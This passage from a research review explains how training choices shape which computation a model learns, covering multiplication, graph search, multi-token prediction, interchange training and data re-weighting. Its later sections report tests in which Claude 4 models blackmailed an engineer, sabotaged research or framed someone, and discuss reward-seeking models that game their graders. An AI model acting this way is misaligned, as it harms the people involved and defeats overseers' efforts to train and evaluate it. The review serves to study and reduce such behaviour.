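|---|---|---|
| Force (its size and two components) | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse (its axes, direction and elongation) | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the representations shifted gradually from one kind to the other. The model with the long context also made more accurate predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the context length by accuracy alone would therefore have led to the model that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues tried a context length of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

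Their evidence calls for care because it comes from probes, not interventions, and because the data was simplified. Every planet orbited one fixed sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on the current position, which both models received. Two successive positions also nearly determine the whole ellipse. Either model could therefore in principle have computed either description, and the probes show only which one it encoded more directly. A stronger test would change the encoded force and check that the predicted path bends as it should.

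### Long multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a task for which ordinary training produced no general solution. They trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. After training on about 80,000 examples, it got roughly 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. A model with twelve layers did no better.

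The numbers in this task start with the ones digit. Write a₀, a₁, … for the digits of one number and b₀, b₁, … for those of the other. The answer's digits c₀, c₁, … then come from a running sum ĉₖ:

ĉₖ = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = the last digit of ĉₖ

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋, the amount to carry

For 12 × 34, ĉ₀ = 2·4 = 8, so the ones digit is 8. Then ĉ₁ = 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, so the tens digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Adding that carry gives ĉ₂ = 1·3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the digit c₃ depends on four products directly and on six more through the carry, so the model needs all eight input digits to get it right.

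Bai and colleagues tracked the loss for each digit of the answer. The model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. By then those four were the only remaining source of error, so they supplied all of the gradient, but their loss still stopped falling. The team also changed single digits of the problem and found that some digits that should affect the middle of the answer had no effect on the model's output there. Training had settled in a *local optimum*, a setting of the weights that small changes do not improve. One plausible reason is that the last digit of a sum is almost impossible to guess without all of its terms, so getting only some of the products right barely improves the model's predictions.

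The same small network can learn the task through *implicit chain-of-thought* training, which Deng and colleagues had developed earlier. At first, each training example includes the written working, which for 12 × 34 would be the partial products 48 and 360 and their running total. After each pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remain. The model then answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing any working.

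Bai and colleagues found a mechanism in this model that the failed one lacked. At a given token position, each first-layer head attends to a pair of digits, typically one from each number, and stores information about their product there. When the model produces a digit of the answer, second-layer heads read only from the positions that store the products needed for that digit. For c₂, these are a₀b₂, a₁b₁ and a₂b₀, along with the products that determine the carry. A linear probe also recovered the running sum ĉₖ much more accurately from this model than from the failed one.

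That suggested a way to do without the written working. The team attached a linear readout to each of two second-layer heads and trained the model to make the readouts match the running sum:

L = L_LM + λ · (average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)² over both heads and all eight digits)

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, zₖ is a head's readout at digit k, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this term, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. It learned the outermost digits first and worked inwards. Its attention patterns resembled those of the implicit chain-of-thought model, but one head instead attended to all the necessary digits at once.

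This is good evidence that the architecture could represent multiplication and that the training signal caused the failure. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their extra loss is specific to multiplication. They also cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95%, so ordinary training doesn't always fail as badly.

### A shortcut in training on correct prefixes

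During training, a model normally predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens, including any it would have got wrong itself. This is called *teacher forcing*. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that teacher forcing can reward a shortcut and leave the real task unlearned.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument differs from an older complaint that small errors compound. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens. But that complaint assumes the model has learned to predict each token well, and they argue that it might not have.

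Their test case is a graph in which several separate paths start from one node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal, and must write out the path from start to goal. Suppose there are two paths, 1→4→7→2 and 1→9→3→6, and the goal is 6.

| Correct answer so far | Next token | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Trace the path backwards from 6 to 3 to 9 |
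| 1, 9 | 3 | Look up the connection that starts at 9 |
| 1, 9, 3 | 6 | Look up the connection that starts at 3, or copy the goal |

Only the first choice requires finding the right path. After that, the correct prefix reveals the path, and the model can look up each next step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once a model has mastered the lookup, its only remaining errors are on the first choice, so it has to learn the entire backward search from that one token. It gets no partial credit, because one wrong step in the search gives a wrong answer. If the search takes l steps and there are C candidate operations for each, the model may have to try something like C^l combinations.

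The experiments confirmed this. The researchers trained Mamba, a different kind of network, as well as transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2 Large, on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same size and shape, the models were right about one time in d, where d is the number of paths, which is no better than guessing. To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models a random first node. The models followed the path from that node almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

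Writing the answer backwards largely solved the problem, because there is only one way back from the goal at each step. The researchers also tried *teacherless* training, which replaces the correct answer tokens in the input with a placeholder, so that the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most of the others the models could not even fit the training data.

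Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure on graphs with as few as nine nodes, but disputed the explanation. Several small changes made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. One was to hide or replace some of the correct answer tokens, which interferes with the lookup. Others left the lookup available, such as asking for the path to a node partway along instead of always to the end, or mixing paths of different lengths. According to Frydenlund, all these changes give the model shorter versions of the backward search to learn from. If so, the shortcut matters less than the lack of easier steps towards the full task.

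All the changes worked less well as the graphs grew, and the experiments went no further than five paths and 15 nodes per path. The changes were also sensitive to the set-up. Asking for nodes partway along the path succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original ones. In another experiment, the models had to begin by listing the first and last node of every path in matching pairs. They identified both sets of nodes but usually could not match them up, and learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Since that task involves no choice between paths, Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in following a chain of connections and has little to do with planning.

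In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) later found conditions under which next-token training succeeds on much larger graphs. They used one fixed graph of up to 50,000 nodes, which the model memorised connection by connection during training instead of reading it from the prompt. They then trained the model to predict the first step towards the goal on 75% of the paths. On the rest, it predicted the first step correctly up to 100% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the later steps of any path.

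The embeddings suggest how the model chooses the first step. The first and last nodes of a path had ended up closer to each other than to those of other paths, although they are not directly connected, so the model can compare the goal with each neighbour of the start and pick the closest. This arrangement appeared even when the model trained only on individual connections, for which a lookup table would have been enough. On small graphs, gradient descent could find such a table in two steps, while the more useful arrangement took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can only partly explain why training produces this arrangement instead of the table. Next-token training can therefore find global structure that its loss does not require, and the failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found depends on how the problem is presented to the model.

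### Predicting several tokens at once

Another way to weaken the shortcut is to have the model predict further ahead. In *multi-token prediction*, it predicts the next k tokens from the same prefix, usually with a separate output layer for each:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), with m running from 1 to k

Here T is the length of the text and pₘ is the probability from the m-th output layer. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. In the example above, a model with k = 2 that is given only "1" must predict both 9 and 3. It can't look up the 3 from the 9, because the 9 is not yet in its input. When the trained model generates text, it uses only the first output layer and produces one token at a time.

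Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models on graphs with two paths of five nodes. With k = 2 and half a million examples, accuracy reached 100%. Next-token training stayed at 50%, which is chance, however much data the models had. The team also tried two harder puzzles, with these results for different values of k (accuracy in per cent):

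| Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown: reach a target number by arithmetic | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT: make a set of logical conditions true | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 82.8 | 87.5 |

The gain was large on the logical puzzle and small on the arithmetic one.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the method helps only by blocking the lookup. They used graphs that branch at every step, so the previous node never determines the next. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited.

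Their explanation is that the extra target makes working backwards easier to learn. They proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs with two paths of three nodes. The first layer learns to find the goal, and the second finds the node that leads to it. Next-token training entangles the training signals for the two layers, whereas the extra target gives the first layer its own signal. A standard eight-layer model trained on larger graphs showed similar attention patterns, which fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than an intervention would be.

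The benefit may also extend to tasks with many right answers. In one toy task from *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, by Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), a model that has learned a graph of parents and children must produce new triples of two siblings followed by their parent. It needs to choose the parent before writing the siblings. After teacherless training, a two-billion-parameter model produced more triples that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data than it did after next-token training. The next-token models also learned the task, but less well, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as a difference in how much data the methods need.

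*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of training a model to predict later tokens. The training pulls together the model's representations of different histories that lead to the same later token, even when those histories lead to different states. This is useful when the histories do lead to the same state. In principle, predicting later tokens could also help with the problem that Vafa and colleagues found, where models confused states with the same legal next moves, since such states often differ in which moves are likely two steps later.

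But the loss depends only on where a path leads, not on the steps in between. Zhong and colleagues showed this with a tiny model and two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. They trained the model to predict both the next state and the one after it. The model learned that A leads to C, but it also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. Because D leads to E, strengthening that step helped the model predict E two steps after A.

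Their remedy is to penalise the model when the representation it predicts for a later step differs from the one it actually has on getting there:

L_latent = Σₖ ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − hₙ₊ₖ₋₁‖²

Here ĥₙ,ₖ is the representation that the model at step n uses to predict the token k steps ahead, and hₙ₊ₖ₋₁ is the model's actual representation just before that token. A similar term pulls the prediction towards the embedding of the correct token. Zhong and colleagues report fewer illegal shortcuts with these terms in tests on artificial graphs and Manhattan taxi routes.

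Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2, already use multi-token prediction, but their adoption of it is not in itself evidence that it improves their abstractions. According to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 uses a short look-ahead to make text generation more efficient.

### Training on swapped activations

The methods so far make a network more likely to learn the intended computation, but they don't check whether it does. *Interchange intervention training* builds this check into the loss. It applies activation patching during training, whereas the previous section described patching as a way to test a finished model.

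Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The designer first writes the intended algorithm as a *causal model*, a set of variables with rules for computing each from the others. The designer then assigns each intermediate variable to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick two inputs, a base b and a source s.
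2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable V the value it would have for the source. Record the output.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the part assigned to V with its activations from the source.
4. Penalise the network if its output differs from the algorithm's.

The loss is

L = Σ over b, s of Loss( Swap(C, b, s, V), Swap(N, b, s, Π(V)) ),

where C is the algorithm, N is the network, Π(V) is the part of the network assigned to V, and Swap gives the output after the replacement. Because the activations from the source come from the same network, the gradient also improves the way it computes them. Designers normally add this loss to the ordinary one.

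Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that computes "x and y", which should be true only when both inputs are. The algorithm has two variables, V₁ for the value of x and V₂ for the value of y. The network has two hidden units, one assigned to each:

h₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y

h₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network answers True if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. This is correct for all four inputs, but each unit contains a little of the other variable. We can see this with a swap in which the source is (true, false), the base is (false, true), and the first variable comes from the source.

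| | First variable, from the source | Second variable, from the base | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | True | True | True |
| Network before training | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05, so False |
| Network after one update | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.13, so True |

The last output also reflects small changes to the other weights. Before the update, the network matched the algorithm on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, which is an *interchange accuracy* of 81.25%. After a single update, it matched on all 32, and its answers to ordinary inputs had not changed.

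A larger experiment used pictures made of four handwritten digits. The digit at the top left determined which of the other three was the answer. The test pictures had digits in places where they never appeared in training, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right.

| Training method | Correct answers on the test | Interchange accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus readouts trained to name each digit | 0.0% | 20.5% |
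| Ordinary, plus new pictures made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange, plus readouts | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange, without swaps between different places | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The readouts are the same kind of aid as the auxiliary loss for multiplication, but they didn't help here on their own. They encourage the network to represent each digit without training the later layers to use it correctly. The last row shows that swapping alone wasn't enough either. The method worked only when the researchers also moved activations from one place in the picture to another, which trained the later layers to handle, say, a 1 at the top right. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the network the information that the places are interchangeable, and pictures with swapped digits provided nearly as much of that information.

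Results on a language task give a better reason to work on the activations. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When they added new sentence pairs made by exchanging phrases, the model answered perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy. Interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy to nearly 100%. So the extra data had taught the model to answer correctly without the intended intermediate step, or at least without placing that step where the researchers wanted it.

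The method worked less well on a task in which a network reads a command and plans moves on a grid. When the test required longer sequences of moves than the training data contained, interchange training raised accuracy from 5.7% to 10.2%, and adding readouts raised it to 25.8%.

#### The strict variant

If the loss reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the parts assigned to variables behave as the algorithm requires. But the method never swaps the rest of the network, so other parts may still affect the answer. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, one node computes it, and two spare nodes add x and −x to the output. The spare contributions cancel on every ordinary input, and swapping the assigned node gives the right result. But with base x = 1 and source x = 4, swapping only the spare node that adds x changes the output from 5 to 8.

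Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore added a penalty for this:

L_strict = Σ over b, s of Loss( y_b, Swap(N, b, s, U) )

U is a part of the network with no assigned variable, and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. Swapping U should not change the answer. The team used this strict variant to build a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Most implement short programs, and one implements a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names. In the 16 models they studied most closely, the network's answer on the validation data matched the algorithm's after every swap of an assigned part, and no swap of an unassigned part changed the answer. With the original method, swapping some unassigned parts had large effects.

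The collection is for testing the tools that researchers use to find circuits, which is difficult in ordinary models because nobody knows their true circuits. Earlier evaluations had not shown which of two search methods was better, testing connections by intervening on them or learning which parts of the model to keep. On the models in this collection, intervening was clearly better.

Even here, the known circuits may be incomplete. When the researchers set parts not assigned to a circuit to zero instead of swapping them, some did affect the output. Zeroing is an unreliable test, though, because it can put a network into a state it never normally enters. Each model also performs only one small task, so a tool that works on these models could still fail on a large language model.

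### What the designer has to know

All of these methods require the designer to know something about the right answer, and interchange training requires the most. A designer who could write down the whole algorithm might not need a network, but the algorithm can be partial. In the task with four digits, it specified how the first digit selects another but left the network to learn to recognise handwriting, for which nobody has a simple rule.

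Partial knowledge still has to be quite precise. The designer must decide where in the network to put each variable, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) cautions that different choices can give different results. Geiger and colleagues got nearly perfect results in BERT when they assigned their variable to the sixth layer or later, and worse results when they assigned it to one of the first few layers. In the picture task, layers near the output did not work. Some true hints also don't help, such as the readouts in the picture task and the matching pairs in Frydenlund's graphs.

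Specifying the wrong algorithm could be worse than specifying none. In the bracket task, counting brackets and checking their nesting give the same answers on every training string. If the designer wrongly specified counting, the network could reach zero loss on both the answers and the swaps, and it would have been trained to use the heuristic. The method can make a network follow the specified algorithm, but the designer cannot tell from the loss that the algorithm is wrong unless the training data contains a case where it fails.

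Other methods need less specific knowledge. Continuous coordinates suit any problem about positions in space, noisy histories suit any model that takes its own predictions as input, and multi-token prediction requires choosing only how many tokens ahead to predict. But these methods give less assurance that a model will learn the intended abstraction. With continuous coordinates and noise, Liu and colleagues' model predicted orbits well but still encoded ellipses more directly than forces until they added the assumption about how much of the history matters.

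Implicit chain-of-thought training takes knowledge of the task in a more convenient form, as examples with written working. Bai and colleagues' network learned from such examples which products to store in which attention heads, so the researchers did not have to decide this themselves. People can often supply such examples for tasks whose internal computation they could not specify.

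## Choosing and weighting the training data

Besides adding written working to the examples, developers can choose which examples to use, or how much weight to give each one, to make a model more likely to learn the intended abstraction. It is hard to predict which examples will do this. In the bracket task, the obvious choice is to add strings like `))((`, labelled False, because a model that only counts brackets gets them wrong. Wang and Murfet tried the harder task of changing which rule a model learns by using only strings on which the counting rule and the intended rule give the same answer.

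*Patterning* is a method its developers describe as the reverse of interpretability. Researchers start with the internal structure they want and calculate which changes to the training data should produce it.

### How simple a solution is

The method comes from Bayesian statistics, in which one analyses all possible settings of the weights instead of following one training run. The *posterior* is a probability distribution over these settings that gives more probability to those that predict the training data well. When two solutions predict the data equally well, the posterior favours the one with more nearby settings that also predict it well.

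The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures this room. Let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. Then

λ = −log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ], in the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

λ is the number of times the volume of low-loss weight settings halves when the permitted loss halves. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area, and λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value, so the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = ½. A lower λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that it constrains the weights less.

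For two solutions A and B with the same training loss and n training examples, the posterior odds are roughly

log(odds of A against B) ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) · log n.

With 10,000 examples and a complexity difference of 1, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution. So if researchers can find data that make the unwanted solution more complex, or the wanted one simpler, the posterior should shift towards the one they want.

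### From susceptibilities to data weights

A *susceptibility* is the rate at which some property of the posterior changes as one training example gains weight. Suppose a small fraction h of the training distribution moves to an example on which the model's loss is ℓ. The average loss L becomes L + h(ℓ − L), which multiplies the posterior probability of each setting of the weights by a factor proportional to

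exp( −nβh(ℓ − L) ),

where β is a constant that controls how strongly the posterior prefers a low loss. Settings that do badly on the example lose probability. For a small h, the average of any quantity φ over the posterior therefore changes by −nβ · Cov(φ, ℓ − L) · h, where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Dividing by nβh gives the susceptibility,

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

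To study one attention head, Wang and Murfet let φ be the increase in loss when only that head's weights change. To study a whole solution, they use the increase in loss at nearby weight settings. The average increase is the solution's learning coefficient, up to a constant factor. They estimate the covariance by adding random noise to gradient descent, so that the weights move around near the trained solution, and recording the losses along the way.

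With several quantities and many examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix with one row for each quantity and one column for each example. If dh lists small changes in the examples' weights and dμ lists the resulting changes in the averages, then

dμ = χ · dh.

The researchers know the dμ they want and need to find dh. Since there are usually far more examples than quantities, many choices would work. The smallest is

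dh = χ† · dμ, where χ† = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹.

This form of the pseudoinverse χ† assumes that no row of χ is a linear combination of the others. Some targets may be impossible to reach by re-weighting the available examples.

In the bracket task, χ has two rows. χᴺ lists each string's effect on the complexity of the Nested solution, and χᴱ lists its effect on Equal-Count. To favour Nested, the target is to lower its coefficient by a small amount ε and raise Equal-Count's by the same amount. Write a for the sum of the squared entries of χᴺ, c for the same sum for χᴱ, and b for the sum of the products of their matching entries. The formula becomes

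dh = ε / (ac − b²) · [ (a + b)χᴱ − (b + c)χᴺ ].

If a = c, then (a + b) equals (b + c), and each string's change in weight is proportional to χᴱ − χᴺ. An example with three strings, where a = c = 5 and b = 1, illustrates this.

| String | Effect on Nested's complexity | Effect on Equal-Count's complexity | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | −0.5ε |
| Second | 0 | 2 | +0.5ε |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0 |

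Multiplying the changes in weight by the effects gives −ε for Nested and +ε for Equal-Count, as intended. The third string keeps its weight because it affects both solutions equally. With real data, a and c may differ, so the gap is only a convenient approximation.

### Strengthening and preventing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried the method on an *induction circuit* in a small language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. An induction circuit continues sequences that have appeared before. If a text contains "the cat" and later another "the", the circuit raises the score of "cat" as the next token. One head in the first layer records which token came before each position, and a head in the second layer uses that record to find and copy what followed the earlier "the".

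The team split the susceptibility matrix into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern in the heads' responses. Earlier work had found that the second-largest pair links repeated sequences to the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model. Under the formula, changing the circuit therefore means re-weighting tokens according to that pair's data pattern. The tokens with the strongest scores were often parts of rare biological terms that had already appeared in the text.

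The team trained four models on each of four versions of the training data, in which these tokens had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss. Tokens with the opposite score kept a weight of 1, and those in between got an intermediate weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. Models with the normal weight of 1 usually had one and sometimes two. Higher weights made the heads appear sooner, and models with a weight of 4 often had three.

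This confirms that the calculation found the right tokens, although one might have guessed that a model would not learn to copy repeated sequences that never counted towards its loss. A simple search for repeated pairs of tokens might have found mostly the same examples. The method would be more useful when nobody can guess which data a circuit depends on.

Changing the training data can also affect parts of a model other than the intended one. In a separate experiment, the team replaced runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces by hand. This disrupted the structure the model used to distinguish long runs of spaces, as intended, but it also changed how some heads responded to numbers.

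### Choosing between two bracket rules

For the bracket task, the team measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models, which ranged from following Equal-Count to following Nested. They looked for strings whose susceptibilities differed greatly between these two extremes and found two recognisable types.

- **Almost nested** strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. They had high susceptibilities for Nested, so adding more of them should make Nested more complex and favour Equal-Count.
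- **Almost equal** strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their running count is mostly below zero, as in `)))(()`. They had high susceptibilities for Equal-Count, so adding more should favour Nested.

Both rules reject both examples, so neither string alone distinguishes between them. The team generated more strings of each type, made one enriched dataset from each type, and trained 100 new models on each dataset and on the original. Accuracy again means agreement with Nested on the strings omitted from training.

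| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The opposite change made Nested more common, but many models still did not learn it. Wang and Murfet think the first change had a larger effect because almost nested strings were rarer in the original data. In this task, it was much easier to make every model learn the heuristic, which most learned anyway, than to make them learn the intended abstraction.

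The team also measured the learning coefficients of 15 of the original models on each dataset. As predicted, the almost nested strings raised the coefficient for models that followed Nested and left it almost unchanged for models that followed Equal-Count. The almost equal strings were predicted to make Equal-Count more complex, but they lowered the coefficient for every model, and most for Nested, so they favoured Nested by making it simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the formula may have failed here because it describes tiny changes in the data, and adding a batch of new strings is a larger change.

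The experiment shows that the choice of data can affect which rule a model learns even when every example fits both rules. The method required models that already followed each rule, which the researchers identified using the omitted strings. In practice, someone who has those strings could simply add them to the training data instead. Estimating susceptibilities also takes a lot of computation, and Wang and Murfet have not tried it on models larger than the one with 3 million parameters.

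### Whether training follows the posterior

The calculation describes the posterior, but developers train models by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet cite some theoretical and experimental support for the idea that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours, but they treat it as a hypothesis.

In the bracket experiments, the data affected the learning coefficients as expected for one dataset but not for the other. The outcome of training matched the coefficients for both datasets, because each time the models moved towards the rule that had become relatively simpler. This supports the hypothesis, but only in two cases from one task.

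Other results fit it less easily. The posterior does not depend on the starting weights or the order of the data, yet both strongly affected which rule Li and colleagues' models learned. If each training run is treated as a random draw from the posterior, the formula predicts a very lopsided split between the rules unless the two coefficients are almost equal. With 10,000 training examples, a 7 to 3 split requires a difference of only about 0.09, though the smaller terms that the formula leaves out might also explain a split. Training length also affected the outcome in those experiments. The posterior may correctly predict which way a change in the data pushes training, but not how many models learn each rule.

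### Examples that include reasons

Developers of commercial models choose training data by experiment, because nobody can list the candidate solutions for such a model and measure the complexity of each. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in tests that used fictional scenarios. In these tests, an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

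The team concluded that the problem came mostly from a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model used tools on its own. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

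The team first trained the model on similar scenarios in which it resists the temptation. About 10,000 such examples lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instructions before training. The model resisted the temptation in these examples too, but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

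The most efficient dataset was quite different from the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice that follows the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
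| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasons in these datasets are part of the visible response, since the team had turned off the model's separate thinking mode.

Including reasons in the training examples may help because the model must also learn to predict the explanation. An example that shows only that the model declined to blackmail someone fits both a general principle and a narrow rule about similar scenarios, but the narrow rule is less useful for predicting an explanation. However, a model can learn to explain something separately from learning to do it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with addition. The fall in misbehaviour shows that the training affected the model's actions as well as its explanations, but it does not show how, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they lack complete explanations for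 several of their results.

The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the advice's quality. To make the advice dataset, the team had Claude draft each response, then review and rewrite it using the relevant part of the constitution. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% without the rewriting and about 1% with it, but rewriting can improve the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. A cleaner test would keep the recommended action the same and change only the explanation.

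The evidence that the advice data generalises is stronger. On a broader automated assessment of behaviour, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better overall than the ones trained on up to 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on scenarios like the tests. Training on something close to a test can therefore make the test less informative without fixing the wider problem.

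The team also used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on generated documents the way pretraining trains it on ordinary text. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the character the documents described.

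### When varied training favours an unintended strategy

Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety helps. They added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. Performance on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the request. One would expect this if variety makes narrow heuristics less useful, because a rule that works only in simple chats earns less reward when the tasks differ more.

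Variety favours any strategy that works across many tasks, though, and the intended strategy may not be the only one that does. A model could also work out what the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, is likely to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, and points out that adding training examples may not remove this tendency. In the bracket task, adding `))((` with the label False would rule out Equal-Count, but a reward-seeking model has no fixed answer that a new example could contradict. If it predicts the grader correctly, it earns full reward on every example, and where the grader is wrong it earns more than a model that does what the developers intended.

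Whether such a strategy spreads depends on how common it is at the start and how much extra reward it earns. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of this idea with a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces each according to how far it beats the group's average. The Beam team found that a behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning helped to predict its frequency after reinforcement learning, but that adding its advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. They fitted the equation's one constant, κη, to a single training run and compared its predictions with the results of 318. For the reward itself, the equation is

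dR/dt = κη · σ,

where R is the average reward and σ is the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. If all the answers earn the same reward, σ is zero and there is nothing to select between. So when an intended strategy and a reward-seeking one score equally well, the reward does not favour either, and their frequency at the start of reinforcement learning matters more. This is a reason to choose the earlier training data carefully.

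*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, shows how variety could tip the balance. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about the grader in an attempt, a its average reward when it does, and b its average reward when it relies on ordinary skills for that task. Its expected reward is

R = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and p and b each written as a logistic function of an adjustable number, following the gradient of R moves those two numbers at rates proportional to

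- p(1 − p)(a − b) for reasoning about the grader, and
- (1 − p) · b(1 − b) for the ordinary skill.

Suppose p = 0.01, a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. The two rates are about 0.003 for reward-seeking and 0.21 for the ordinary skill, so the ordinary skill improves 70 times as fast and can catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Now suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and that the habit of reasoning about the grader carries over from each task to all the others while ordinary skills do not. Reward-seeking then improves at a combined rate of about 3, while each ordinary skill still improves at 0.21 from its own task. In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be for it to win.

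The result depends on the assumption that reasoning about the grader transfers well and ordinary skills do not. An intended abstraction that carries over between tasks would benefit from more varied training in the same way. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checks it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

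To find out whether real models become reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They used synthetic document fine-tuning to train two copies with opposite beliefs. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. For the other, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

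Δ = logit(rate of double quotes in the first copy) − logit(rate in the second copy),

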